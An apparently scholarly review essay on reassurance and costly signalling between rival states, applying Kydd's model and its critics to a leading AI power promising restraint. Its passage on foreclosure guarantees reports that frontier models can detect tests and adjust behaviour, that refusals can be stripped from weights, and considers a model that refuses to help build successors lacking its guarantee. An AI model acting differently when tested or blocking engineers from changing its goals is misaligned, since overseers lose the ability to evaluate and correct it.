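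Reducible costs can make a small act persuasive. During the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, President Kennedy evacuated the families of American personnel from the naval base at Guantánamo. The evacuation reduced what the United States stood to lose in a war, without improving its odds of winning. Soviet intelligence also reported an order for American hospitals to prepare for casualties, and Quek notes that the report was among the last that the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev received before proposing a settlement. A promise can work in the same way. In a hypothetical case, a state that converts a tank factory to make tractors recovers its money only if it continues not to need the tanks.

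Expense alone doesn't reassure anyone, however. If the states in Kydd's game could burn money instead of playing the first round, a security seeker would pay up to 2*t*/3 to be trusted, because trust gives it a chance of joint cooperation in the main round. An expansionist would also pay up to 2*t*/3, because trust gives it a chance of exploiting the other state. With these payoffs, burning money can't separate the two types. A reassuring act has to take away something that an expansionist wants and a security seeker doesn't, such as the ability to attack.

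### Too cheap to believe or too risky to send

Offensive realists doubt that suitable acts are often available. They hold that states must assume the worst about each other because no higher authority protects them. They argue that if states feel insecure, a revealing concession would expose even a security seeker to intolerable danger, and that if states feel safe, expansionists can make the same concession while they wait for a better opportunity. Yoder and Haynes report that critics of reassurance call this a "Goldilocks problem" because conditions are rarely just right.

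*Breaking out of the Security Dilemma* (Montgomery 2006) applies the objection to military posture. Jervis thought the security dilemma was mildest when defence was easier than attack and offensive and defensive weapons looked different. Montgomery argues that these conditions don't make it easier for a state to reveal its motives. When defence has the advantage, every state has reason to buy defensive weapons, so buying them proves little, and a security seeker would have to make very large concessions to stand out. Montgomery argues that a state can show its motives without endangering itself only when offensive and defensive weapons differ visibly and neither has the advantage, but AI does not fit these conditions well.

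The political scientist Sebastian Rosato goes further in a 2015 Belfer Center policy brief, *Why the United States and China Are on a Collision Course*, arguing that none of the usual evidence about intentions is reliable. Plans for the use of force are secret, and the few people who know them can lie. Historians with access to the archives still disagree about whether Imperial Germany and the Soviet Union wanted security or hegemony. Arms cuts leave a great power vulnerable and may suggest a lack of resolve, so great powers seldom make meaningful ones. Delegates to the World Disarmament Conference of 1932 could not agree on which weapons were offensive. Even peaceful states sometimes want to look aggressive to deter attack.

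Rosato also argues that knowing a state's goals would not show whether it would attack, since a state that wants only security might seek it by destroying its rivals. This challenges the definitions behind Kydd's model. The model counts a government as expansionist if it would strike first even against a rival it knew to be cooperating. This holds even if the government's motive is safety, since a rival needs to know whether a state would attack it but not why.

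Rosato has since held to this position. *Intentions in Great Power Politics* argues that great powers can rarely if ever be confident of each other's benign intentions, and applies this to supposed cases of mutual trust, such as Britain and the United States between 1895 and 1906. *Competition Under the Security Dilemma* (Rosato 2026) argues that great powers are always in the security dilemma, which almost always makes them compete.

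*Correspondence* (Glaser, Kydd and colleagues, 2015) is one of the responses to Rosato's original article. Kydd's own model contains an answer to the Goldilocks problem. In the model, an expansionist always loses more by cooperating than a security seeker does, so there is always some size of first step that a security seeker will risk and an expansionist will not. Yoder and Haynes add that a rational government cannot ignore such evidence, so a theory of rational states cannot also have them assume the worst whatever their rivals do. They think the pessimists may still be right about how people behave, and their laboratory subjects reassured each other much less often than the model predicts.

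The answer succeeds as logic, but the window can become too narrow to be of much use. With the payoffs above, the loss from cooperating alone, *L* in the earlier calculations, is 1. For other values, the types separate when *a* lies between

2*t* / (*t* + (1 − *t*)*L*) and 2*t* / ((1 − *t*)*L* − *t*)

With trust of one third, the window runs from 0.67 to 2 when *L* is 1, from 0.22 to 0.29 when *L* is 4, and from about 0.105 to 0.118 when *L* is 9. A government that sets *L* high because it fears a decisive strategic advantage could still find a first step that would reveal its rival's type, but the step would have to be small and almost exactly the right size. Such a step therefore exists, contrary to what offensive realists claim, though they may often be right that governments will fail to find it.

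The political scientist Charles Glaser defends restraint on broader grounds, because competition has its own dangers and a government that always assumes the worst is certain to provoke any security seekers it meets. In *Fear Factor*, an essay in Foreign Affairs, Glaser (2024) notes that the standard advice is to deter a greedy state, while an insecure state is a harder problem because of the security dilemma. Glaser also recalls arguing in the 1990s that cooperation and even unilateral restraint could be a state's best route to security. The essay's example is the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, in which the United States and the Soviet Union essentially gave up missile defences that would have threatened each other's ability to retaliate.

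The treaty is good evidence that mistrustful rivals can cooperate, but weaker evidence that they can learn each other's motives, because two expansionists might also have signed it to avoid an expensive race that neither expected to win. Unlike Kydd's, Glaser's case for restraint doesn't depend on every cooperative act being a signal.

Rosato's hardest objection for Kydd to answer is that intentions change. New leaders take office, and existing ones reconsider when technology or the balance of power shifts. In Kydd's model, a state keeps its type from the first round to the second. Suppose instead that a state which has proved itself a security seeker has a 15 per cent chance of becoming an expansionist before the second round. Trust then falls from 1 to 0.85, which is enough for restraint when *L* is 4 (threshold 0.8) but not when *L* is 9 (threshold 0.9). The possibility of change therefore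 matters more when a state would lose more by being wrong. Rosato's argument is much stronger for a technology that might confer permanent dominance than for an ordinary dispute over tariffs or patrol boats.

### Why peaceful aims are harder to prove than resolve

Few scholars deny that states can at least sometimes make threats credible. Yoder (2026), in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, asks why it should be harder for a state to prove that it wants peace than that it would fight. Part of the answer is that a state making threats is tempted to exaggerate how far its position is from its rival's, while a state offering reassurance is tempted to understate the distance.

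A state has reason to reassure its rival only if the rival is unsure of the state's aims and can make itself safer in ways that hurt the state, such as arming or restricting the state's trade. The state's ambitions also can't be too extreme, because the greediest states would rather take what they want immediately than wait. Yoder identifies three barriers to reassurance that arise even when these conditions hold: shifts in power, signals that require sacrifices from honest states, and uncertainty about which issue an act concerns.

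A rising state has to behave well while it is weak, whatever its aims, so its good behaviour is weak evidence of what it will do when it is strong. A rising expansionist has a further reason to cooperate, since seizing territory early could provoke stronger rivals into stopping its rise. Yoder thinks this explains why American observers found China's intentions so hard to judge in the early 2000s. China had shown little sign of wanting to overturn the existing order, but it would have shown just as little if it had been waiting until it was stronger.

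Kydd's model can illustrate the problem. When trust is one third, a first matter worth as much as the main one separates security seekers from expansionists. But if a rising state expects the main matter to be worth twice as much by the time it comes up, *a*, the ratio of the first matter's value to the main one's, falls from 1 to 0.5. This is below the threshold of 0.67, so expansionists begin to imitate security seekers. Threats don't have the same problem, because a rising state that is willing to fight now will usually be more willing later.

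**Signals that can endanger honest states.** A leader who publicly threatens war is penalised only for backing down, so one who means the threat loses nothing by making it. Yoder finds few reassuring signals that work this way. Arms cuts, forgone expansion and arms control agreements that favour the other side can all leave an honest state more vulnerable to its rival or to a third country. A leader who publicly embraces pacifism is also constrained by that commitment when a different enemy appears. Leaders can't count on voters to hold them to a conciliatory promise either, because the public tends to punish concessions more than toughness. These problems are one reason to look for evidence of intentions in domestic policies, which a government may adopt for its own purposes.

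The worked example can include this effect if any state that cooperates in the first round becomes more vulnerable to third countries, which lowers its payoff by 0.1 whichever type it is. With trust of one third, the window shifts from 0.67–2 to 0.37–1.1. Smaller steps become informative because the added loss deters expansionists from taking them, but security seekers will no longer take the larger ones. Once the loss reaches 0.22, security seekers will not take any step.

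States that support an international order may also hold back from contributing because another state is already maintaining it. Britain in the late nineteenth century wanted an open world economy, and it could not tell whether the protectionist United States opposed that order or was just free riding on it. Yoder sees a similar difficulty in American debates over China's reluctance to contribute to global public goods.

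**Uncertainty about which issue an act concerns.** In Kydd's example, a trade treaty paves the way for a security treaty. This depends on a state's attitude to one being evidence of its attitude to the other, but two states' aims may be compatible on trade and incompatible on security. Yoder's main illustration is the South China Sea, which China may want to control for its natural resources, for regional military power, for command of shipping routes or for national identity. The United States would care a great deal about the military and shipping motives and much less about the other two, so Beijing has reason to cite national identity whatever its real motive. Nazi Germany similarly presented its expansion in the 1930s as the reunification of ethnic Germans.

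The confusion can also make a state look worse than it is. In the nineteenth century, the United States quarrelled with Britain over several issues in the Western Hemisphere, all of which mattered more to Washington than to London. These disputes ended in America's favour as its power grew, and the two countries turned out to have largely compatible aims on the questions Britain cared about most. A British government that judged American intentions from the earlier quarrels would have been wrong.

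States engaged in open bargaining have less reason to hide their priorities, because each wants to win concessions on the issues it values most. In the 1960s, for example, the United States signaled that it would not fight over Czechoslovakia, which made its commitment to Berlin easier to believe.

The same barrier applies to restraint in AI, which may show only how dangerous a government thinks the technology is.

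Yoder is much less pessimistic than Rosato. Yoder argues that reassurance is harder than making threats but possible under some conditions, which a worried state can sometimes improve itself. It might withdraw from a region and see how the rising state behaves when free to act as it likes. It might also maintain limited containment regardless of what the rising state does, so that an expansionist has less to gain from pretending to be a security seeker.

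### The price of strict reciprocity

The suggested unconditional policy conflicts with the familiar advice to reward cooperation and punish its absence. In *Trust, cooperation, and the tradeoffs of reciprocity*, Haynes and Yoder (2024) find that strict reciprocity gives hostile states a strong reason to cooperate. This is welcome in the short run, but it makes cooperation weaker evidence of a state's intentions. A government that reciprocates less strictly learns more about its rival's aims but gets less cooperation from hostile states in the meantime. Haynes and Yoder illustrate this tradeoff with British foreign policy before the First World War.

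In Kydd's game, with trust of one third, expansionists imitate security seekers if the first matter is worth less than 0.67 of the main one. This threshold assumes that security seekers always answer cooperation with cooperation. In a variation where they did so only 70 per cent of the time, imitating them would be worth 30 per cent less, and the threshold would fall to 0.47. A first matter worth 0.5 of the main one would then separate the two types, which it would not do if security seekers always reciprocated.

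The policy is hard to carry out because a government that has just learned that its rival is a security seeker will want to cooperate every time. If an expansionist rival foresees this, posing as a security seeker becomes as useful to it as before. Sometimes withholding cooperation also means that some security seekers meet defection after taking a real risk, and they may conclude that they misjudged the other side.

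How strictly a government should reciprocate depends on what it most needs. If a hostile rival's cooperation would itself prevent a disaster, for instance by slowing a dangerous AI project, securing that cooperation through strict reciprocity may matter more than learning why the rival cooperated. If the greater danger is what the rival will do later with more power, learning its motives may matter more. In that case, the government should be wary of offering rewards for restraint so generous that every type of state would accept them.

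## Models of a leading AI state promising restraint

A rising state can behave well until it is strong enough to stop doing so, and its rival has most to fear if the rise ends in permanent dominance. Patell and Guest examine this extreme case. They suppose that AI is about to give the United States a decisive strategic advantage. They ask how the United States could convince a rival that it would not use this advantage to destroy the rival's sovereignty, which they call "trampling". If it cannot, the rival may start a preventive war before the United States becomes too strong to resist.

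In this section, restraint means that a state acquires the most powerful AI but does not use it to threaten its rivals' survival, whereas earlier sections used the word to mean not racing. A promise of this kind of restraint would matter most if governments had failed to agree to slow down. Patell and Guest think it would serve the United States' own interest, because a war with a near-equal power would be extremely damaging to the United States even if it stood a good chance of winning.

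### A choice the rival has to make early

The paper's appendix models this as a game between two states, here called the leader and the rival.

1. The leader, which knows whether it is a security seeker or an expansionist, sends a signal of restraint and decides how costly to make it.
2. The rival sees the signal but not the leader's type. It either attacks, which ends the game and harms both sides, or waits.
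3. If the rival has waited, the leader gains a decisive advantage and chooses whether to exploit it.

The rival knows everything except the leader's type, but it must act before the leader's behaviour can reveal it. The paper gives the payoffs as variables, and the numbers below are illustrative.

| | Leader, if a security seeker | Leader, if an expansionist | Rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rival attacks | −4 | −4 | −4 |
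| The leader exploits its advantage | 0 | 6 | −10 |
| The leader leaves the rival alone | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The rival always loses 4 if it attacks. If it waits, it loses 10 if the leader exploits it and nothing otherwise. Without a signal, it therefore attacks if it puts the chance of exploitation above 0.4, so it needs trust of at least 0.6 to wait. If its trust is 0.5, it starts a war, and half the time the leader would have left it alone.

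### Why paying for trust fails

Suppose the leader tries to prove its good intentions by paying a sunk cost, which is spent upfront regardless of what it does later. A security seeker would pay up to 4, because it would lose that much in a war. An expansionist would pay up to 10, because being believed would both avert the war and give it the prize of 6. An expansionist will therefore match any payment a security seeker is willing to make, so the rival learns nothing from the payment. The expansionist would burn more money than the security seeker to be trusted, whereas in Kydd's game both types would burn the same amount.

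Instalment costs fail for the same reason. The leader bears them in later years however it behaves, so they do not make exploiting its advantage less attractive.

These results apply when both types lose the same amount by an act of reassurance. Kydd's first round worked because an expansionist lost more by cooperating than a security seeker did. To distinguish the types with the numbers here, an act would have to make an expansionist lose at least 10 and a security seeker no more than 4. Few acts could produce so wide a gap, since an expansionist that expects to dominate the world also expects to recover most of what it gives up.

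### Penalties larger than the prize

A leader that ties its hands accepts a penalty that it incurs only if it breaks its promise. This doesn't normally reveal its type either, because both types make the promise: a security seeker never expects to incur the penalty, and an expansionist can decide later whether to keep its word. But if the penalty is at least 6, even an expansionist gains nothing by exploiting its advantage. The rival can then safely wait without knowing which type it faces, so this pooling equilibrium is peaceful.

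The required penalty grows if an expansionist is also afraid to leave its advantage unused, perhaps because the rival might catch up. If it expects to lose 2 by holding back, the penalty must be at least 8. If it fears holding back at least as much as war, a penalty of 10 or more does separate the types. The security seeker makes the promise, while the expansionist refuses and accepts a war now. The rival then learns which type it faces, but war occurs whenever the leader is an expansionist.

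No one seems likely to impose penalties this large. Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, particularly if the United States seemed to gain by it. Foreign governments usually punish bad faith by refusing to cooperate later, but a state with a decisive advantage might no longer need their cooperation. The United States would still lose something by ruling as a tyrant instead of prospering as an admired leader, but they think this loss is probably too small to make a promise credible on its own.

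Reducible costs are more promising because they don't depend on anyone's willingness to punish. The leader hands over something valuable at the start and recovers it by keeping its word. In the model, a deposit worth at least 6 keeps the peace just as a penalty of that size would. But the leader also loses the deposit if the rival attacks anyway, a risk that a public vow doesn't carry. A cautious leader would want to know in advance that the deposit would satisfy the rival.

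### Changes in power and in motives

Patell and Guest identify two problems that a decisive advantage makes worse. One is the power shift problem, which Yoder described for rising states, whose good behaviour while weak is poor evidence of what they will do when strong. A shift in power can also make a penalty less effective. A deposit of $1 trillion might deter the United States today, but if AI made the country ten times richer, the same sum would be a much smaller share of its wealth, and the prize might have grown as well.

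The type shift problem is Rosato's objection that motives can change after a state has signalled them. In AI competition, the prospect of dominance may make a government more ambitious. No official has ever held this kind of power, so a rival has no record to help it judge how anyone would use it.

The appendix gives a limit for how much of this risk a rival will accept. Suppose the rival is sure that the leader is a security seeker today. It waits as long as the chance that the leader will become an expansionist is no greater than

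*w* / *v*

where *w* is the rival's loss from war and *v* is its loss from being trampled. In the example above, the limit is 40 per cent. If the rival thinks that being trampled would be 50 times as bad as war, it is only 2 per cent. If it expects a nuclear war nine tenths as bad as being trampled, it is 90 per cent. A rival's fear of nuclear war may therefore do more to keep it from attacking than anything the leader promises.

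The appendix applies this limit to tied hands, where it fits poorly. A penalty larger than the prize restrains even an expansionist, so a change of motives undoes the promise only if the new leaders want domination enough to accept the penalty. A large enough penalty could therefore protect against changes of government as well as deceit. Regular diplomacy can also help by giving the rival recent evidence of the leader's aims, though an insincere leader could easily say the same things.

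### Making exploitation impossible

A leader could also try to make exploitation impossible. Patell and Guest call such a step a foreclosure guarantee. If the rival were sure it worked, neither the leader's type nor the size of the prize would matter any longer.

The guarantee might require developers to remove or suppress any ability of their AI systems to design revolutionary weapons, carry out devastating cyberattacks or run highly effective influence campaigns in other countries. These abilities may emerge as a system becomes more capable in general, so it would not be enough for developers to avoid adding them on purpose. Alternatively, the systems could have the abilities but refuse to use them to violate another country's sovereignty, even if their own government ordered it.

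Developers do not yet know how to make a model refuse reliably, and users often find ways around its limits. Proving to a foreign government that a model will refuse would be harder still. Rendall and colleagues note that frontier models can often detect tests and sometimes adjust their behaviour in response, so good test results might not show what a model would do in a crisis. Anyone with access to a model's parameters can also easily remove its trained refusals, so the rival would need evidence that nobody had altered the model since the inspection. It would also need to know that the leader had no second, secret model, which might require tracking large amounts of computing power across the country.

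Even a model that always refused to help with an attack might speed up ordinary science and produce technologies that an army could use without further help from AI. A ban wide enough to prevent this would also block much useful research.

Models also help build their successors, so the guarantee would have to pass from each generation to the next. Patell and Guest consider a model that would help build a new system only if the new system had the same guarantee. They warn that this could be dangerous, because engineers may need to change a model's goals to prevent accidents, and the guarantee would stop them. A government could use the same technique to make a malicious principle permanent.

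### Model specifications, chips and institutions

Patell and Guest think the United States could begin some weaker measures soon. One is to write respect for sovereignty into model specifications, the documents in which developers set out how a model should behave. The wording could come from existing commitments, since the United States has already pledged to respect other countries' sovereignty in the UN Charter and in the Shanghai Communiqué with China. The clause would have some value as a signal even if officials could get around it, and more if removing it required a public procedure. But it would be a guarantee only if models reliably followed their specifications. Spending heavily to make models obedient would be weak evidence of restraint, since an expansionist government also wants its AI to follow instructions.

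Limits could also be built into the hardware that runs AI. Engineers have proposed flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, mechanisms that could prevent this hardware from producing systems with certain dangerous abilities. In 2025 the developers of the idea estimated that the technology might still need several years of work. It would also not solve the problem of inventions with both peaceful and military uses.

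Institutional checks on the American government would require less new technology. The government could appoint officials with a long record of caring about sovereignty, although they too might change once they had overwhelming power. It could record and audit any use of models stripped of their sovereignty clauses. The Pentagon's most secret weapons projects, called Special Access Programs, can receive a waiver that limits reporting to a handful of senior lawmakers and staff. Congress could forbid that waiver for weapons developed with AI. But a rule about such weapons might convince a rival that they were coming soon, and so increase the fear it was meant to reduce.

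Congress could also take a larger part in decisions to use force, so that a president who attacked without its approval would face greater political consequences. The existing rules have gaps. The War Powers Resolution requires the president to report the start of hostilities within 48 hours and to end them within 60 days unless Congress approves. In 2011, however, the State Department's legal adviser argued that American operations in Libya did not count as hostilities under the resolution. One bill to replace it covered combat by members of the armed forces that lasts, or that the president expects to last, more than a week. That bill might not cover a quick attack carried out entirely by machines. A president who cites extraordinary circumstances can also keep most members of the intelligence committees uninformed about covert action, and can renew the secrecy after 180 days.

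These checks would slow down a president and make a secret attack harder. They would do little to prevent an attack that most of Congress supported, which a foreign government also has reason to worry about. Patell and Guest accept that each measure would probably be inadequate alone but hope that several together might be enough. That is plausible only if the measures fail for different reasons, and a sovereignty clause, an audit rule and a careful appointee might all disappear after one election.

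### Assets in escrow and weapons that lock themselves

Escrow, a deposit held by a third party, is the clearest example of a reducible cost. But the terms are difficult to set, because a leader that gets its deposit back on a fixed date can wait and attack the next day. Patell and Guest therefore suggest placing a large number of AI chips in a country that the United States does not control. American companies could use the chips remotely for as long as the United States kept its promise, so the deposit could stay abroad indefinitely. If the United States broke its promise, the host country could seize or destroy the chips.

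A deposit that would deter an expansionist may be larger than any American government would agree to hand over. It might also lose its value as AI made the country richer, so the two researchers suggest increasing it over time or depositing things that AI could not make more plentiful, such as treasured historical artefacts. The leader might also take the deposit back by force. The host could destroy the chips as soon as it saw an attack, so the leader would have to strike the host and the rival at the same time. But the host would have to be willing to defy a state that had just shown it could defeat a great power.

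Patell and Guest also discuss two kinds of automatic lock. "Active shields", an idea from the engineer Eric Drexler's 1986 book *Engines of Creation*, are weapons that work only in defence. To reassure a rival, they would have to make up most of the leader's arsenal, and the rival would need to know that the leader had no unrestricted replacements. They would also have to identify attacks correctly, even though the owner might fake an attack to unlock them and an enemy might hide a real one to keep them locked. A simpler lock, such as one that disables a missile when it enters a particular country's airspace, would be easier to check because it depends only on the missile's location.

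Under "automatic degradation", a leader that struck first would automatically lose something important, such as the power supply to its military data centres. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran included a similar penalty. If a participant reported a serious breach, UN sanctions would return unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. An automatic penalty is more credible if nobody can cancel it, but then a false alarm could cripple an innocent country.

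These devices are far outside normal policy. Patell and Guest think the United States is very unlikely to accept them today, and they do not claim that it should. A state that can bind itself so firmly might also face pressure to make other concessions. Rendall and colleagues expect that AI could help states make binding commitments, and that this would create opportunities for both coercion and cooperation.

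### When the rival doubts that dominance is near

The game assumes that the leader is certain to gain a decisive advantage unless the rival attacks. In practice, a rival may doubt that such an advantage is possible, that the United States is close to one, or that it would use one to trample others. Patell and Guest argue that each doubt reduces the reassurance the rival needs.

Suppose the rival thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a decisive advantage is possible, a 50 per cent chance that the United States will get one if it is, and an 80 per cent chance that it would then exploit it. The overall chance of exploitation is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.8, or 20 per cent. This is below the 40 per cent limit, so the rival waits even though it thinks the United States is probably expansionist. If the first two chances rose to 80 per cent each, the overall chance would be 51 per cent and the rival would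 attack. Modest measures that lowered the chance of the United States exploiting an advantage from 80 to 60 per cent would bring the overall chance down to 38 per cent and prevent the war.

The rival may also doubt that an attack would work. If an attack had only an even chance of stopping the American programme, the limit in the example would double to 80 per cent, because the rival might suffer a war and still face a dominant United States. And if the rival expects to catch up in ten years, it has to believe the promise only for that long.

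Some of these doubts are well founded. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Fearon argues that AI is unlikely to free any state from the threat of nuclear retaliation. To disarm a nuclear power, an enormous number of things would have to go right at the first attempt, without a realistic test beforehand. A state facing near-perfect missile defences could also smuggle small nuclear devices into the attacker's cities. *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won't end nuclear deterrence*, an interview summary, adds that even a strike that was 95 per cent effective would leave Russia or China able to do unacceptable damage. It also notes that the United States did not use its early nuclear monopoly to conquer the world. This restraint is some evidence about American motives, but a few years' lead in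 atomic bombs gave the United States much less than the lasting dominance that rivals might fear from AI.

Others are less confident that nuclear deterrence would hold. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, argues that a large lead in AI could make it possible for one nuclear power to disarm another without suffering devastating retaliation. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller advises a country that is ahead not to exaggerate what AI will do for its military power, since a rival may act on the exaggeration. Avoiding such claims is difficult in the United States, where companies have strong reasons to make them to investors.

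The risk of preventive war also depends on how fast AI progresses. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* argues that a very sudden leap in American capabilities could take China by surprise, while very slow progress might never produce a decisive advantage. Progress over months or years would probably give China time to notice and respond, so a preventive war is most plausible, and a promise of restraint most useful, at that pace. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either power going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over research that looks harmless, but they think the risk would be much greater if one side's AI were visibly improving itself very quickly.

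### Restraint as a general foreign policy

In *AI and Grand Strategy*, published by the think tank CSIS in January 2026, Erica Lonergan and Benjamin Jensen use "restraint" in another sense. They recommend a foreign policy that avoids military commitments abroad and puts economic strength first. In their view, nuclear deterrence already keeps the United States safe, and China's pursuit of AI dominance is not an existential threat. An AI gap between the two countries would matter only if it were large enough to endanger the American homeland. Washington could therefore rely less on trade restrictions and more on the partnerships that supply it with chips and minerals.

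Patell and Guest ask how to make China less afraid of American AI, while Lonergan and Jensen give Americans reasons to be less afraid of Chinese AI. If Lonergan and Jensen persuaded Washington, the United States would have less reason to race out of fear, and having fewer bases and interventions might make it look less threatening.

The policy is an ambiguous signal, though. It includes looser regulation, heavy investment in data centres and an effort to stay ahead in AI, all of which a suspicious rival could interpret as racing. It would also replace some soldiers with drones and other AI-enabled weapons. A government that expected to dominate the world later might willingly bring its troops home now, so the power shift problem remains. Lonergan and Jensen also observe that American military operations seem to be increasing, and that the second Trump administration's first year included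 overseas raids and threats to seize territory. Such actions make any American promise to respect sovereignty harder to believe.

### The view that no promise could be enough

In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue against relying on promises. A state that alone had superintelligence could probably dominate its rivals completely, they argue, and Russia, for example, would not be reassured by American promises of peaceful use. They therefore expect states to sabotage any project that seems about to produce such a system, and they want to turn this impulse into a stable deterrent called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. States would tell each other which activities could provoke sabotage, especially letting AI conduct AI research without human involvement. They would respond to such activities in steps and add inspections over time.

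This objection is convincing against a bare promise, and Patell and Guest largely agree. It is weaker against deposits, locks and technical limits, which do not require the rival to believe in anyone's good intentions. Patell and Guest also complain that the argument ignores how trust could be built deliberately. Both approaches are difficult because a government needs detailed knowledge of its rival's AI projects, whether to check a guarantee or to decide when sabotage is justified.

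Mazarr (2026) argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that threats of sabotage between the United States and China would make war more likely. Neither country could hit the hundreds of relevant targets in the other without nuclear weapons, and neither would know when to strike. Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive through many small and uneven advances, none of which would make one country supreme. In that case, the two countries could promise not to attack each other's AI programmes, a more modest pledge than promising not to exploit a decisive advantage. Mazarr accepts that they trust each other too little for promises to solve the problem alone, and relies mainly on making each society harder to attack. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also prioritise resilience over winning the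 race or slowing it down.

Resilience makes a preventive attack less likely to succeed and so less tempting, but it can also undermine reassurance. A leader that protects its data centres removes one of the few penalties that its rival could impose later if the leader broke its word. Hendrycks and Khoja want AI projects to remain vulnerable, so that a rival can stop a bid for dominance without starting a major war. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Mueller notes that a state cannot maximise both its protection and the vulnerability that reassures rivals. Leaving American AI open to attack would also be difficult, because many private companies own it and much of it has backups.

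## What laboratory and survey experiments show about reassurance

The deposits, locks and small first steps described so far can reassure a rival only if the rival draws the right conclusion from them. In the models it always does, because every player calculates correctly and expects others to do the same. Several political scientists have tested how real people respond, either in laboratory games played for small sums or in surveys about an imagined crisis.

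### Kydd's game with real players

Yoder and Haynes ran Kydd's two-round game at Purdue University with 321 participants, nearly all undergraduates, and collected 8,046 observations over 18 sessions. In each game they paired two players at random and made each a security seeker or an expansionist. Players knew their own type but only the probability (1/3, 1/2 or 2/3) that the other was a security seeker. The first round was worth between 0.2 and 2 times as much as the second, in which a player could win up to a dollar. Between rounds, players saw each other's move, guessed each other's type for a prize of 50 cents and stated how confident they were.

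Yoder and Haynes chose conditions that favour cooperation, because a theory that fails an easy test is unlikely to pass a harder one. For 14 of the 18 combinations of trust and stakes, the model predicts that two security seekers will always cooperate in the second round.

Pairs of security seekers cooperated most often when the first round had intermediate stakes, as Kydd's theory implies. Expansionists became much less willing to cooperate in the first round as its value rose from 0.2 to 0.4 of the second round's. Security seekers' willingness held steady up to 0.6 and then fell. As a result, security seekers made up less than 60 per cent of first-round cooperators at the lowest stakes and nearly 85 per cent at the highest. Players responded to this difference, and their trust rose more after seeing a rival cooperate when the stakes were higher.

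The amount of cooperation was far below the predictions, however.

| Behaviour | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Two security seekers cooperate in the second round, with trust of 2/3 | Always | 54 per cent at best, when both rounds were worth the same |
| Two security seekers cooperate in the second round, with trust of 1/3 and a first round worth 0.4 to 1 times the second | Always at 0.8 and 1, sometimes at 0.4 and 0.6 | 20 to 40 per cent |
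| A security seeker defects in the first round although cooperating would pay | Never | 43.4 per cent |

Kydd concluded that security seekers can reassure each other however little they trust each other at first. In the laboratory, security seekers with low trust were less likely to cooperate in the first round and less likely to end up cooperating in the second. Yoder and Haynes do not think this refutes the model's logic, because the range of first steps that separates security seekers from other types narrows as trust falls. But the result undermines the hope that two deeply suspicious governments need only find the right first step.

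Players seemed to want proof even when the odds already favoured trusting each other. At a trust level of 2/3, security seekers should have cooperated in the second round regardless of the first round's stakes. Instead, their second-round cooperation again peaked when those stakes were intermediate, which was when players could learn most about each other from the first round.

This caution cost participants money. When trust was 2/3 and the first round was worth 0.6 times as much as the second, a security seeker who cooperated in the first round could expect to earn $0.91 over the game, compared with $0.65 for one who defected. These figures are based on how the other participants actually played, so the risk of meeting a security seeker who defected out of fear does not explain the defections.

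Some players may have defected because they disliked risk, but many also misread their rivals. Yoder and Haynes compared security seekers who cooperated in the first round with those who defected when they should have cooperated. After seeing the other player cooperate, the cooperators raised their trust by 0.254 on average and the defectors by 0.189. The cooperators guessed the other player's type correctly 79 per cent of the time and the defectors 65 per cent. A dislike of risk could explain the defections but not the less accurate guesses, because players earned money for guessing correctly.

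Only some players assumed the worst, so Yoder and Haynes look for the causes of this pessimism in psychology, national culture and domestic institutions rather than in the lack of a world government.

The laboratory game also penalized players only mildly for cooperating alone, so cooperating required much less trust than it would in a contest with more to lose. Even at the highest stakes, where cooperation was most informative, about 15 per cent of the players who cooperated were expansionists, and a government that feared permanent subordination might find that risk too high.

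### People who discount good news

Yoder and Haynes's players were strangers, but governments already have strong opinions about the countries they judge. In *The Price of Peace*, Kertzer, Rathbun and Rathbun (2019) ran two survey experiments on the American public about the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran. The people most likely to change their beliefs were those who needed reassurance least, so the costly signals drove opinions further apart. They explain this by motivated scepticism, the tendency to accept information that fits one's outlook and dismiss the rest.

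Opinions can also diverge without any bias. Suppose an act is three times as likely to come from a security seeker as from an expansionist. An observer with trust of 0.5 should raise it to 0.75, while one with trust of 0.1 should raise it only to 0.25. The gap between them grows from 0.4 to 0.5, although both have reasoned correctly. The second observer would need another equally informative act to reach 0.5. The laboratory results are better evidence of faulty reasoning, because Yoder and Haynes had told every player the true odds.

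Whether or not the audience is biased, a signal is least likely to persuade the people whose distrust is causing the problem. An American gesture of restraint might convince Chinese officials who already favour slowing down, but not the others. Its effect on Chinese policy would then depend on which group made the decisions. Kertzer and colleagues conclude that a state trying to reassure another needs to know something about the outlook of the people it wants to convince.

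### Which costs people notice

Quek tested the four kinds of cost described earlier, mainly to study signals of resolve. With sunk costs, tied hands and instalments, a low-cost signal was no more credible than a free one, and credibility rose sharply only when the cost was high. Reducible costs, which a sender can recover by keeping its word, improved credibility even when they were low.

If people judge reassurance in the same way, Kydd's advice to deeply suspicious states becomes harder to follow. Such states have to begin with a small step, and a rival that ignores small costs might learn nothing from it. Reducible costs might avoid this problem, which is a point in favour of ideas such as keeping AI chips in a third country. But a deposit large enough to convince people may still be too small to stop an expansionist from breaking its promise, which would let the expansionist exploit their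 trust.

Senders and receivers can also interpret the same cost differently. In an experiment Quek published in 2016, senders with more resolve were more likely to pay sunk costs, so the payments contained information about resolve, but receivers did not find threats more credible when senders had paid.

Takei, Moon and Imada (2026), in *Audience costs in the eyes of an adversary*, looked for a similar gap with tied-hands signals. In October 2025 they asked 1,404 Americans about an imaginary dispute over a US military base abroad. In one version, a foreign leader threatened to remove the base by force and then did nothing. In another, the leader neither made a threat nor acted. Respondents expected the leader to lose support at home for backing down. The share who thought the leader's own people would approve was 28.6 percentage points lower after the empty threat.

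The share of respondents who expected approval fell by 30.0 points when a dictator made the empty threat and by 27.1 points when an elected leader did, a difference that was not statistically significant. Theorists had expected a smaller drop for dictators, because citizens cannot vote them out. The share who thought an attack likely also rose by similar amounts, 23.7 points for the dictator and 21.8 for the elected leader.

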